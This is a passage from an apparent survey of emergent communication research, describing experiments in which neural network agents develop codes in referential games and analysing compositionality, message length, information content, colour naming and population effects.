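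In a second game, the message was too short to give each letter its own block of symbols. Three letters from an alphabet of six would need nine two-valued symbols, and the message had eight. The 216 possible objects still fit into the 256 possible messages if the sender encodes each whole object as a single number. If the letters stand for 2, 3 and 4, the number is 2 × 36 + 3 × 6 + 4 = 94, or 01011110 in binary. Some pairs of agents reached a code of this kind, but only after the researchers penalised the sender for reusing messages, kept successful rounds in the receiver's view and optimised the sender first. As in Kharitonov and Baroni's entangled code, one rule covers every object, although the symbols don't each belong to one letter.

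In *CtD*, short for "composition through decomposition", Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026) use a separate training step to teach agents individual words. In this first step, the sender describes several targets that share exactly one concept, such as a blue circle and a blue square. It can send only entries from a codebook, a fixed-size list of vectors adjusted during training, and each entry serves as a word. In the second step, the sender uses the same codebook to describe objects by several concepts at once. The test descriptions, such as "red square", never appear as descriptions in training.

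The table gives the agents' accuracy on these new descriptions. The middle column covers agents that had practised only single concepts before the test and had never sent a combined description.

| Objects | Second step only | First step only | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of five attributes | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Images of coloured shapes | 26% | 81% | 99% |
| Images of two digits | 41% | 89% | 81% |
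| QR codes | 98% | 48% | 95% |

Learning the concepts first improved the results for the first three kinds of object. For the lists and the coloured shapes, each word matched exactly one concept. These codes scored 0.98 and 0.84 on the bag-of-symbols measure, but only 0.05 and 0.07 on positional disentanglement because their words have no fixed order.

The QR codes serve as a control. They contain the same kind of information as the lists, but no part of the picture looks like "red" or "square". On the QR codes, the agents did best without the first step, and their words matched the concepts poorly. As in Chaabouni and colleagues' experiments, the agents could handle new combinations without a compositional code.

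Carmeli and colleagues also varied the number of targets in the first step. With one target instead of two, accuracy on the lists barely changed, but the compositionality scores fell nearly to the level of a random code. The sender can infer the concept "blue" from a blue circle and a blue square, but not from a blue circle alone.

With this method, the researchers decide in advance what the concepts are and group the training objects by them. They also set the number of words equal to the number of concepts, and the length of each message equal to the number of concepts it has to express. For photographs of everyday scenes, where the 80 concepts were kinds of object, compositionality was lower and the results were less clear. Carmeli and colleagues leave open how a sender could find the basic concepts without anyone grouping the examples for it.

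## How long the messages are and how much they tell

Agents that can end a message at any point also settle on how long their messages are. In human languages, common words tend to be short, a pattern called Zipf's law of abbreviation. Researchers have confirmed it in 986 languages, about 14% of those spoken today (Ferrer-i-Cancho, *On the class of coding optimality of human languages*, 2025). The usual explanation is that people save effort by shortening the words they use most, although some random processes produce the same pattern.

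In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether two neural networks would follow the law. They used a reconstruction game with 1,000 inputs that had no attributes, so each was just an item on a list. Messages could have up to 30 symbols, and both agents were LSTMs. As with words, some inputs came up far more often than others. The $r$-th most common input had the probability

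$$p(r) = \frac{1/r}{\sum_{k=1}^{1000} 1/k}$$

The most common input came up in 13% of rounds, 1,000 times as often as the rarest. The reward didn't depend on message length.

For the comparison with human languages, the alphabet had 40 symbols, one of which marked the end of the message. The shortest possible code uses the end marker alone for the most common input, one symbol before the marker for the next 39 inputs, and two symbols for the other 960. The table gives the average length of several codes, weighted by how often each input or word comes up. The English and Arabic figures cover the 1,000 most common words of each language.

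| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible code | 2.29 |
| Arabic | 3.14 |
| English | 3.68 |
| Agents with a penalty on length | 7.22 |
| Random typing | 21.30 |
| Agents without a penalty | 29.40 |

Without a penalty for length, the agents' messages were nearly as long as the game allowed and almost 13 times as long as necessary. The most common inputs had the longest messages, the reverse of Zipf's law. To test whether this was chance, Chaabouni and colleagues randomly reassigned the messages to the inputs 100,000 times. The real code had a longer average message length than nearly all the shuffled ones. They cite a large survey of human and animal communication that found no system with this pattern.

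### Where the length comes from

To test whether training lengthened the messages, Chaabouni and colleagues examined senders before any training. An untrained sender picks every symbol, including the end marker, with equal probability, so its messages are no longer than random typing would produce. With an alphabet of five symbols, random typing gives an average length of 7.56 symbols if each input must have its own message. After training, the average was 26.98.

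The effect of training is less clear with 40 symbols. A random typist then hits the end marker about once in 40 keystrokes, so its messages average about 21 symbols. Most of the excess length in the table would therefore exist without training, so the five-symbol result is better evidence that training lengthens messages.

Chaabouni and colleagues then gave 50 untrained receivers messages from several codes and measured how far apart the networks' internal states were after reading different messages. The further apart two states are, the more easily the receiver can learn to give them different answers. The trained senders' long messages produced larger distances than any other code, including English words, Arabic words and the shortest possible code. A sender therefore benefits from long messages, because the receiver can tell them apart more easily, and loses nothing by sending them.

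*Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* attributes the receiver's advantage to the number of possible messages, which grows with length. That can't be the whole explanation, because there are already 1,561 possible messages with at most two symbols before the end marker, and only 1,000 inputs. It's also unclear why the most common inputs had the longest messages. Perhaps training pushed those messages furthest towards the length limit because their inputs came up most often.

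The tendency also appears outside LSTMs and reconstruction. Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, trained a different type of network on a discrimination game, using Gumbel-softmax instead of REINFORCE. The agents could vary the length of their messages, but after training every message had the maximum length.

### A price for every symbol

People pay for long messages in time and effort. Chaabouni and colleagues gave their sender a similar cost by adding a penalty to the training loss:

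$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L}(i, \hat{\imath}) + \alpha\,|m|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(i, \hat{\imath})$ is the receiver's error when the input is $i$ and its answer is $\hat{\imath}$, $|m|$ is the length of the message, and $\alpha$ is the penalty for each symbol. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the average length fell to 7.22 and the code followed Zipf's law. Messages grew steadily longer from the most common input to about the 40th, then stayed at about the same length. They were still about twice as long as English words.

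With an alphabet of 1,000 symbols and a length penalty of $\alpha = 1$, the code was nearly as short as possible. With higher penalties the researchers couldn't train the agents to communicate, and even moderate penalties reduced the number of successful runs. They relate this to Zipf's view that language balances accuracy against effort.

Based on a rough calculation, a heavy length penalty probably prevents learning by making the sender stop sending distinct messages before the pair has developed a code. If a receiver ignores the messages but has learned how common each input is, its average error is about 5.2, so perfect messages can reduce it by at most that much. With 1,000 symbols, an untrained sender's messages are almost as long as the limit allows. If $\alpha$ is 1, cutting a message from 30 symbols to one reduces the penalty by 29. The sender gets this reduction immediately, whereas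 the error falls only after the receiver has learned what the messages mean.

### A lazy sender and an impatient receiver

Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020), in *LazImpa*, looked for a way to shorten messages without this problem. They used the same game, again with 40 symbols and a limit of 30. They first checked which symbols the receiver used by replacing the symbol in one position with a random one and recording whether the receiver's answer changed. In the ordinary agents' messages, only about 3.3 of 29.6 symbols made a difference, and these were always at the end. When the researchers counted only those symbols, the message lengths followed Zipf's law and came close to the shortest possible code.

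The test can miss informative symbols, because when two symbols carry the same information, replacing either one leaves the answer unchanged. Some of the symbols that made no difference may therefore have carried information that another symbol repeated.

Rita and colleagues then changed both agents. Their "impatient" receiver guesses the input after every symbol, and its loss is the average error of all these guesses:

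$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}(i, \hat{\imath}_k)$$

Here $T$ is the number of symbols and $\hat{\imath}_k$ is the guess after symbol $k$. Nearly all the guesses are right if the message identifies the input at the second symbol, but most are wrong if it does so only at the 25th.

Their "lazy" sender pays a price per symbol that depends on the pair's accuracy:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{accuracy}^{45}}{10}$$

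The penalty on message length is about 0.0009 at 90% accuracy, 0.064 at 99%, and 0.1 at 100%. The agents can therefore try long messages early in training, and the penalty becomes noticeable only when they already understand each other. This matters because ordinary agents began to succeed only when their messages exceeded 25 symbols.

| Code | Average length, all inputs equal | Average length, weighted by frequency | Symbols that affect the answer |
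|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agents | 29.6 | 29.9 | 3.3 |
| Lazy sender and impatient receiver | 5.5 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Human languages (average of four) | 5.5 | 3.6 | – |
| Shortest possible code | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

Neither change was enough by itself. With only the impatient receiver, the code followed Zipf's law, but messages still had about 20 symbols. With only the lazy sender, almost nothing changed. The ordinary receiver relies on the last symbols, so shortening the messages lowered accuracy, which removed the penalty. The impatient receiver moves the useful symbols to the front, so the lazy sender can drop symbols from the end. About 40% of the symbols in the final code still had no effect on the answer.

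The close match with human languages is partly due to the choice of settings. When messages were limited to 20 symbols instead of 30, their unweighted average length fell to 4.4, and with an alphabet of 10 symbols it rose to 10.8. The tendency for common inputs to have shorter messages is more robust, since it held for every alphabet size that Rita and colleagues tried.

These agents thus developed a human-like property only after the researchers added penalties modelled on human speakers and listeners. Carmeli and colleagues can get language models to shorten their messages by asking them to, but agents trained from scratch need a penalty during training. *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations* (2026) lists effort, impatience and noise that interferes with the messages as constraints that may be necessary for Zipf's law.

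### What long messages are good for

Noise can also make extra symbols useful. On a bad telephone line, people repeat themselves or spell out a name before anyone asks. Linguists call the ways speakers deal with misunderstanding "repair". In *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025) call repair implicit when the speaker prevents the misunderstanding.

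Researchers tested whether agents would learn to repeat information in their messages. The sender saw a photograph and sent ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20, and the receiver had to find the photograph among as many as 1,024 candidates. In the noisy version, each symbol had a fixed chance of reaching the receiver as "unknown". The sender never learned which symbols had been lost, only whether the receiver had chosen correctly. Ten symbols can carry about 43 bits, and identifying the photograph takes at most 10 bits, so the messages had plenty of room for repetition.

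The table gives the success rates of agents that trained with 1,024 candidates. For the noise-trained agents, each symbol had a 50% chance of being lost during training.

| Training | 1,024 candidates, no noise | 1,024 candidates, half the symbols lost | 4,096 candidates, no noise | 4,096 candidates, half the symbols lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 99% | 11% | 97% | 6% |
| With noise | 99% | 82% | 97% | 68% |

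The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the two codes. Receivers trained without noise had never encountered the "unknown" symbol, so they may have failed partly because the input was unfamiliar. Lowe and colleagues warned about this kind of test. The noise-trained agents' score is better evidence of redundancy, since they found one photograph among 1,024 in 82% of rounds with about half of each message.

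Redundancy didn't reduce success on clear messages when the agents had trained with many candidates. When they had trained with only 16 and were tested with 1,024 and no noise, the pairs trained with noise won 55% of rounds and those trained without it won 67%. Message length was fixed, so the experiment shows that agents can use spare symbols to protect a message, but not that they would choose to send longer messages when the channel is noisy.

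Redundancy can protect a message against lost symbols, but it doesn't add detail. Samiei and colleagues point out that it can't help when the message leaves out something the receiver needs. For example, saying "dog" three times doesn't tell the receiver which of several dogs is meant.

### Counting information instead of symbols

The length of a message doesn't show how much the receiver can learn from it. The standard measure of that is entropy, which depends on how many different messages the sender uses and how often it uses each:

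$$H(m) = -\sum_m p(m)\log_2 p(m)$$

If the sender always sends the same message, the entropy is 0 bits, however long that message is. Two equally common messages give 1 bit and eight give 3 bits. If one message is sent in half of all rounds and two others in a quarter each, the entropy is 1.5 bits.

In Chaabouni and colleagues' game, the agents' code wastes symbols without conveying any unnecessary information. Each of the 1,000 inputs needs its own message, and given how often each input comes up, any successful code has an entropy of about 7.5 bits. This applies to both the shortest possible code and the agents' code, whose messages average 29.40 symbols. A message with 29 symbols and an end marker could carry about 153 bits, so the agents used about a twentieth of their messages' capacity.

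But the sender in that game couldn't have succeeded by conveying less. Testing whether agents avoid conveying unnecessary information requires a game in which the sender knows more than the receiver must learn. Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019) designed two such games in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*.

In one game, the sender saw a number from 0 to 255, written as eight binary digits, and sent a single symbol from a vocabulary of 1,024. The receiver was given the last $k$ digits and had to output the whole number, so it needed $8-k$ bits from the sender. If it had five digits, eight different messages were enough, one for each combination of the first three digits. A sender with a separate message for each of the 256 numbers would win just as often, but its messages would carry 8 bits instead of 3.

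The reward is the same for both codes, but in successful runs the entropy stayed close to the minimum whenever the receiver lacked at least one digit, and it rose with each further digit the receiver lacked. This was true with Gumbel-softmax, REINFORCE, and the hybrid of REINFORCE and backpropagation.

The exception was the game in which the receiver already knew the whole number. It needed no message, but the sender's messages still carried considerable information. Kharitonov and colleagues shuffled the messages among the rounds, and the receiver did just as well, so it was ignoring them. When the receiver doesn't use the messages, nothing pushes the sender to simplify them.

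In the other game, the sender saw images of two handwritten digits and the receiver had to name the class that the two-digit number belonged to. The researchers sorted the 100 numbers into between 2 and 100 classes, so the receiver needed between 1 and 6.6 bits. The entropy of the messages again stayed near this minimum, well below the 10 bits that the vocabulary allowed. The sender apparently worked out the class and sent that instead of describing the digits.

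In some runs, the sender's messages had more entropy than necessary before training, and the entropy then fell towards the minimum. In others, it started too low and rose. The fall suggests that agents don't end up with simple codes just because training rarely finds richer ones. Kharitonov and colleagues suggest that rich codes are difficult to coordinate because the receiver has to learn to read every message the sender uses. It has far less to learn with eight messages than with 256.

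This helps explain how agents play the game with pairs of photographs. Kharitonov and colleagues note that naming one of about 500 categories would take about 9 bits, while comparing average brightness takes only a few. If agents tend to send the least information needed to win, they have little reason to develop names for categories, so a richer language requires a task that can't be won without one.

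In the number game, the researchers also allowed messages of several symbols. The entropy still tracked how much information the receiver needed, but it exceeded the minimum by more when the agents had more possible messages. The pressure to send no more information than needed therefore weakens in the larger message spaces used in most later games.

### Why the channel matters

With Gumbel-softmax, lowering the temperature makes the training signals more like single symbols. Kharitonov and colleagues found that lower temperatures led to messages with less entropy in both games.

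They also gave the agents images with random labels, which a pair can learn only by memorising each image. Networks with a continuous link between sender and receiver memorised almost all the labels within 150 passes through the training data, while agents with a nearly discrete channel were still below 20% after 200. When only half of the labels were random, the agents with the nearly discrete channel learned the correct labels and kept their high accuracy on new images. The continuous networks gradually learned the false labels as well and did worse on new images. Discrete messages thus limited what the two networks could memorise together.

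Human languages seem to economize on information in a similar way. Kharitonov and colleagues give the example of words for relatives. Most languages distinguish grandmothers from grandfathers, but few have separate words for a mother's mother and a father's mother, because the extra words would make communication only slightly more accurate.

### Colour names

Agents' colour names can be compared directly with people's, because the World Color Survey recorded how speakers of 110 languages name the same 330 colours. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues trained agents on these colours. The sender saw one colour and sent one of 1,024 words, and the receiver chose between that colour and one distractor.

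The researchers measured two properties of each set of colour names. Complexity is the number of bits the words carry about what the speaker means. If all 330 colours are equally common, four words that each cover a quarter of them give a complexity of 2 bits, and a separate word for every colour gives 8.4 bits. Accuracy is the number of bits a word gives the listener about the colour, assuming the speaker's idea of the colour is slightly fuzzy. At equal complexity, words that group similar colours are more accurate than words that group unrelated colours.

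A naming system is efficient if its accuracy is close to the highest possible for its level of complexity. Earlier research had shown that human languages are efficient in this sense. The agents' systems came about equally close to the limit, and their complexity ranged from 0.84 to 2.8 bits, almost the same range as in the surveyed languages.

The agents' codes were too simple to win every round. Chaabouni and colleagues also made artificial codes by sorting the colours into clusters, and these needed between 3.12 and 5.39 bits to win every round, depending on how similar the target and distractor could be. The best agents' codes had 2.17 to 2.68 bits and won between 95% and 99% of rounds.

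The choice of distractors probably explains part of the efficiency. In every game, the researchers required a minimum distance between the target and the distractor, because agents failed to learn when the two could be very similar. A sender can then use one word for neighbouring colours without causing confusion, as with the sheep and goats that rarely appeared together.

The discrete channel also mattered. Agents trained with REINFORCE, which uses single symbols throughout, developed the simplest codes. With Gumbel-softmax, higher temperatures led to more complex codes, which were also clearly less efficient at the highest temperature. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that the efficiency of human colour words may come from the use of discrete words, not from anything specific to human biology. In *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues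 (2020) had found a similar near-optimal balance in a different colour game.

But efficient colour names are not necessarily human-like. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, generated 800 artificial naming systems by picking a few colours at random as centres and naming the other colours after nearby centres. These systems tended to be more efficient than the human ones, but 38% of them did not closely resemble any language in the survey. Efficiency near the limit is therefore only weak evidence that agents divide up colours as people do. Chaabouni and colleagues had also found that their agents' categories differed partly from human ones.

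Carlsson and colleagues then trained agents in a game where the receiver picked from all 330 colours and earned more for a choice closer to the target. Single pairs of agents often developed codes more complex than any human system. The game may explain this, since a receiver choosing between only two candidates needs less information. When each new sender instead learned from the names used by the previous one, without any game, the codes tended to be too simple, and about 6% used a single word for all colours.

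Combining learning with game play worked best. Each new sender learned from 300 examples of its predecessor's names, and the new pair then played the game before passing its own names on. After up to 250 generations, all the codes were within the human range of complexity and were more similar to human languages than the random systems were. Even when the researchers started from efficient systems that didn't resemble human ones, the agents' codes moved closer to the survey's languages.

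These agents invented their colour words, unlike agents that first learn colour words from people and then train on reward. Another way to get human-like words is to make simplicity part of the training objective. Carlsson and colleagues report that Tucker and colleagues did this in 2022 and obtained codes that were nearly optimal and similar to human ones. *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* applies a complexity constraint to a colour game. Such results support the theory that human colour words balance simplicity and accuracy, but they are weaker evidence about what a referential game produces without that constraint.

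## Larger games and populations of agents

Most of the codes described so far came from a single pair of agents, often playing with few distractors or in a small artificial world, and their oddities might result from that small scale. To test this, Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022) used more images, candidates and agents in *Emergent Communication at Scale*.

### From 16 candidates to 1,024

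The sender saw a photograph and sent ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20, which allows about ten trillion messages. The receiver tried to pick out the photograph from up to 1,024 candidates. The photographs came from ImageNet or from CelebA, a set of 200,000 celebrity face pictures. Both agents processed the photographs with a fixed network trained on ImageNet without labels.

Training became unstable as the number of candidates grew. With the usual methods, average success during training fell from 98.9% with 20 candidates to 76.0% with 1,024, and it varied widely between seeds. A penalty that kept the sender's symbol probabilities close to those of a slowly changing average of its earlier versions raised success to 99.8% and 98.3%, respectively. A poor score in a large game may therefore be due to the training method rather than the game.

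Small tests also hid differences between codes. On 16 ImageNet candidates, all pairs scored above 99.7%, however many candidates they had trained with. On 1,024 candidates, pairs trained with 64 won 87.4% of rounds, those trained with 256 won 93.3%, and those trained with 1,024 won 96.1%. This fits the finding that agents tend to send little more information than their task requires.

The table gives the results for faces. For the last two columns, the researchers froze the sender and trained new receivers on its messages for 10,000 steps. Some of these receivers had to find the target among 4,096 candidates, and others had to name the person.

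| Candidates in training | Success on new photographs | Topographic similarity | New receivers: finding the target | New receivers: naming the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 74.5% | 0.32 | 56.3% | 15.5% |
| 64 | 80.2% | 0.29 | 66.5% | 23.1% |
| 256 | 85.0% | 0.31 | 76.6% | 33.7% |
| 1,024 | 89.0% | 0.30 | 83.6% | 44.0% |

Harder training made the codes work better on new photographs and more useful to new receivers, even for a task the sender had never trained on. Topographic similarity hardly changed, and it had no significant correlation with success on either collection. Measuring the similarity of faces by 40 labelled attributes, such as glasses and blond hair, gave the same result. The researchers suggest that the agents may describe unlabelled features, such as forehead shape, or use synonyms, which lower the score.

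Success with new receivers, by contrast, correlated above 0.90 with success on new photographs. Chaabouni and colleagues therefore recommend it as a measure of a code's quality. They acknowledge that this measure reflects how much information the messages contain and not whether they are compositional, so it can't show that a code has become more like a human language. In one version of the test, new receivers had to redraw the face. Their pictures were blurry but usually had the right sex, make-up and hair colour, though the smile was often wrong.

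Even the best codes worked much less well on kinds of photographs the agents had not trained on. Pairs trained on ImageNet with 1,024 candidates won 96.0% of rounds there but, without further training, only 36.7% on faces, where guessing would win about 0.1%. Two pairs whose ImageNet scores differed by 0.23 percentage points won 27.9% and 68.5% of rounds on faces, so their codes must have differed in ways that their ImageNet scores did not reflect.

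### When the receiver learns the training messages too well

A code may also fail on new inputs because two agents have become too used to each other. Rita, Tallec and colleagues, in *Emergent Communication* (2022), give this idea a precise form. They split the training loss of a reconstruction game into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{H(X \mid M)}_{\text{information}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{m}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho^*(\cdot \mid m)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot \mid m)\big)}_{\text{co-adaptation}}$$

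The information part is the uncertainty about the object $X$ that remains after a receiver that knows the sender's code perfectly gets the message $M$. The co-adaptation part measures how far the actual receiver, $\rho$, is from this ideal receiver, $\rho^*$.

Suppose there are two equally common objects, a triangle and a circle. If the sender uses A for the triangle and B for the circle, the messages are unambiguous and the information part is 0. A receiver that gives the right object a probability of 0.6 then has a loss of 0.51, all of it from co-adaptation. If the sender uses A for both objects, the information part is 0.69. The ideal receiver then gives each object a probability of 0.5, and a receiver that matches it has a co-adaptation loss of 0.

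The receiver can reduce only the co-adaptation part. The sender can reduce both parts, by making its messages less ambiguous or by choosing messages that this particular receiver already interprets well. Rita and colleagues prove a similar split for discrimination games.

To see which part of the loss causes trouble, they used a world of one million objects with six attributes of ten values each and trained the agents on only 4,000 of them. They estimated the information part by freezing the sender and training a new receiver on its messages until it could learn no more. The information loss quickly fell to about 0 on both training objects and new ones, so the sender's messages distinguished objects it had never seen. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on the training objects but rose on the new ones, because the receiver could not read the messages about them.

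When the researchers removed co-adaptation, the part of training that adapts the sender to the receiver, the sender's code did about 15 percentage points worse on new objects. Adapting to a receiver pushes the sender towards a code that generalises. But if the receiver has overfitted to the training messages, the sender adapts to a receiver that interprets messages poorly.

Rita and colleagues therefore restrained the receiver in several ways. In the strongest version, they restarted it from scratch after every sender update and trained it only until its results on a separate set of objects stopped improving. In another version, they trained the restarted receiver for a fixed number of steps. They also tried weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small. The table gives the share of attributes that a new receiver recovered correctly on new objects. Guessing would recover 10%.

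| Receiver during training | Attributes recovered, new objects | Topographic similarity | Co-adaptation loss, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained continuously | 58% | 0.22 | 4.64 |
| With weight decay | 72% | 0.25 | 4.29 |
| Weight decay and no layer normalisation | 87% | 0.30 | 2.12 |
| Restarted and stopped early | 95% | 0.39 | 1.10 |
| Restarted, best fixed number of steps | 95% | 0.42 | 0.97 |

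The new receiver in this test learned from the same 4,000 objects and stopped training before it overfit, so the gain comes from a better code and not just from a better receiver. Restarting alone does not explain the gain. When restarted receivers trained for more than about 250 steps per update, the codes were about as poor as with the ordinary receiver, and weight decay helped without any restarts. Similar restraints on the sender did not help as much.

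In this experiment, topographic similarity and success on new objects rose and fell together as the researchers varied how long the receiver trained. The ordinary agents were all in a narrow range at the overfitted end. The 2020 comparison of finished codes included only such agents, which may be why it found no link between compositionality and generalisation.

Stopping the receiver's training early also helped with photographs, though mostly when there were few of them. On the full collections, it raised success from 94% to 97% on faces and from 96% to 98% on ImageNet. With only 1% of the photographs, it raised success from 39% to 69% on faces and from 51% to 64% on ImageNet. Small training sets therefore cause part of the failure to generalise. With photographs, however, the better codes did not have higher topographic similarity, and Chaabouni and colleagues found the same in their larger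 games.

### Adding more agents

*On the Role of Population Heterogeneity in Emergent Communication* (Rita, Strub and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which Limor Raviv's team divided 150 people into groups of different sizes to play a communication game. The larger groups developed simpler and more consistent languages. One might expect the same of neural networks, because an agent that keeps changing partners can't rely on one partner's habits.

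Chaabouni and colleagues trained 10 or 50 senders with an equal number of receivers, pairing them at random at each step. Training ten pairs together takes about as much computation as training ten pairs separately, so they also compared the populations with the best of ten separate pairs. The table shows success with 1,024 candidates and how much it fell when the researchers added different noise to the sender's and receiver's inputs.

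| Agents | Success, faces | Loss from noise, faces | Success, ImageNet | Loss from noise, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, average of ten runs | 89.0% | 37.9% | 96.1% | 18.9% |
| One pair, best of ten runs | 90.7% | 35.8% | 97.6% | 27.8% |
| 10 pairs | 91.1% | 37.6% | 95.8% | 14.6% |
| 50 pairs | 90.7% | 38.9% | 95.3% | 15.2% |
| 10 pairs with imitation | 91.8% | 35.5% | 96.8% | 13.5% |
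| 50 pairs with imitation | 92.8% | 32.7% | 96.7% | 12.9% |

Populations were more robust to noise on ImageNet, but 50 pairs did no better than 10 on any of the four measures. The 50 pairs also did no better than the best single pair on success, despite five times as much training as the ten separate runs. Populations improved when the senders copied one another. The program periodically picked a few senders at random and trained the rest of that group to produce the messages of the most successful one. Letting all the receivers vote on the target added a few tenths of a point.

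An earlier preliminary study, *To Populate Is To Regulate* (Fitzgerald, 2019), had more encouraging results. New pairs of agents learned to communicate faster when they inherited image-processing layers from agents in a population than from agents with only one partner. But populations of 6 agents gave better results than populations of 10, so size was not the deciding factor there either.

In their own experiments, Rita and colleagues also found no improvement from larger populations of identical learners, using a reconstruction game with 256 objects. Suspecting that the agents were too alike, they gave each one its own probability of learning from a round. With this mix of faster and slower learners, larger populations developed more structured codes that varied less between runs. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* adds that senders have to learn much faster than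 receivers for this to work. Slow receivers, like those restarted in other experiments, may have less chance to overfit, but the population study did not measure the two parts of the loss.

Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, point to another reason that larger populations don't help. Receivers ordinarily adapt to all the senders they meet, so if five senders use five different codes, each receiver can learn all five, and the senders have little reason to agree on one. The researchers therefore trained each receiver only on messages from its assigned sender, while senders still played with other pairs' receivers. This led to fewer separate codes, and agents could understand partners they had never met in training.

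### Pressures that people face

People would struggle to learn a separate vocabulary for each partner. In a group of eight with 16 things to name, a player whose partners all used different words would have to remember 7 × 16 = 112 words, while a shared vocabulary needs only 16. Galke, Ram and Raviv (2022), in *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution*, argue that this memory limit is one of two pressures whose absence from simulations explains why networks and people behave differently. Networks can usually memorise every partner's habits, so the paper proposes making them too small to store a separate message for each meaning from each agent, which would force them to reuse parts of messages. However, networks that are too small cannot learn at all, and it is not clear how to find the right size.

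The other missing pressure is role switching. People can say whatever they can understand, and they take turns speaking and listening. Only one of the 15 neural experiments that Galke and colleagues list had agents that switched roles. They suggest giving each agent one set of weights for both roles.

Galke and colleagues also list whether each code had to pass to new learners, as human languages pass from one generation to the next. This happened in only three of the 15 experiments. They do not count it as one of their two explanations, but they cite experiments in which codes became more compositional when researchers kept resetting agents, so that the language had to be learned repeatedly.

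### A population whose members both speak and listen

In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) built a population in which every agent acts as both speaker and listener. Each agent has its own weights and no access to another agent's weights, gradients or internal representations. In each round, two agents share only what they see, the symbol and the outcome. However, all agents receive image features from the same pretrained network, so they start with much the same representation of the images.

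One round works as follows:

1. The program draws two agents at random and makes one the sender and the other the receiver. Both see the same candidates, in different orders, and the sender knows which one is the target.
2. The sender gives each of 100 symbols a score and draws one, with high-scoring symbols much more likely.
3. The receiver chooses the candidate that best matches the symbol.
4. If the choice is right, REINFORCE makes the sender more likely to use that symbol in that situation. If it is wrong, the sender does not change, and the receiver finds out which candidate was the target.
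5. The receiver strengthens the link between the symbol and the target. It also adjusts its own way of sending, so that it becomes more likely to use the same symbol for that target among those candidates.

Imitation happens in step 5. Only the receiver learns after a failed round, so the model assumes that the sender's word was valid and the receiver misunderstood it.

An agent uses the same two small networks in both roles. One turns a candidate into a list of numbers, the other does the same for a symbol, and the similarity $s$ between the two lists measures how well they fit. The sender scores a symbol $w$ for the target $t$ by comparing its fit with the target to its fit with the other candidates:

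$$\delta(t, w) = s(t, w) - \log \sum_{j \neq t} e^{\,s(j, w)}$$

Suppose one symbol has a similarity of 4.0 with the target and 3.9 and 0 with the two other candidates, which gives it a score of 0.08. Another has similarities of 3.0 with the target and 1.0 and 0 with the others, which gives it a score of 1.69. The sender prefers the second symbol, although it fits the target less well, because the receiver is less likely to confuse the target with another candidate. When the researchers removed both this comparison and the imitation, agents choosing among ten candidates won 38% of rounds on faces and 10% on everyday scenes, which is chance level.

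Toquebiau and colleagues measure agreement by conventionality, the probability that two agents drawn at random would send the same symbol for the same target among the same candidates. If nine of ten agents use one symbol and the tenth uses another, conventionality is (9 × 8)/(10 × 9), or 80%. The table compares the full model with two variants without imitation, one of which also has half of the agents always send and the other half always receive. Each population had ten agents and played two million rounds.

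| Images (candidates) | Success, full model | Success, no imitation | Success, fixed roles | Conventionality, full model | Conventionality, no imitation | Conventionality, fixed roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour patches (3) | 99.1% | 99.5% | 97.4% | 93.2% | 76.5% | 5.8% |
| Objects in photographs (2) | 99.6% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 94.1% | 53.8% | 1.6% |
| Faces (10) | 97.4% | 98.6% | 88.5% | 82.7% | 68.4% | 13.8% |
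| Everyday scenes (10) | 96.5% | 97.9% | 82.6% | 81.9% | 66.5% | 10.1% |

On colours and objects, populations with fixed roles won over 97% of rounds because the receivers learned each sender's words, even though two senders hardly ever used the same word. For all four kinds of image, switching roles accounts for more of the difference in conventionality than imitation does. Imitation helped agents with fixed roles little, raising conventionality on faces only from 13.8% to 18.9%. This is unsurprising, because the agents that imitated in that version never sent a message.

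Imitation slightly reduced success in three of the four games. When the researchers gave it five times as much weight, success on faces fell to 89.3% while conventionality rose to 87.3%. Agents that imitate also use fewer symbols. On faces, 36 symbols made up 95% of the messages with imitation, compared with 77 without it, so greater agreement may come with a loss of finer distinctions.

Vocabulary size had much less effect on agents that switched roles. With anywhere from 35 to 500 symbols available, they settled on 31 to 35 for faces. With only two symbols, which can single out at most two of ten candidates, they won 19.8% of rounds, almost exactly the 20% limit. Agents with fixed roles kept spreading across more symbols as the vocabulary grew, and their conventionality fell from 80.5% with ten symbols to 6.1% with 500.

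The agents also learn after every round, whereas Chaabouni and colleagues updated theirs after batches of 1,024. In a population of 100 playing with faces, increasing the batch size to 10, 100 and then 500 rounds progressively lowered both success and conventionality. Keeping two agents together for many rounds also reduced success, even when they learned after each round. Agents thus seem to benefit from both learning and changing partners often.

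The method worked with up to 1,000 agents. After each agent had played about 100,000 rounds with pictures of objects, populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 won 99.0%, 97.4% and 95.9% of rounds, with a conventionality of 91% to 92% in all three. Larger groups kept a common vocabulary, but not a noticeably more uniform one. The experiment cannot show whether larger groups of agents develop more structured languages, as Raviv's larger human groups did, because a one-symbol message has no parts.

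### Shared words are easier to learn

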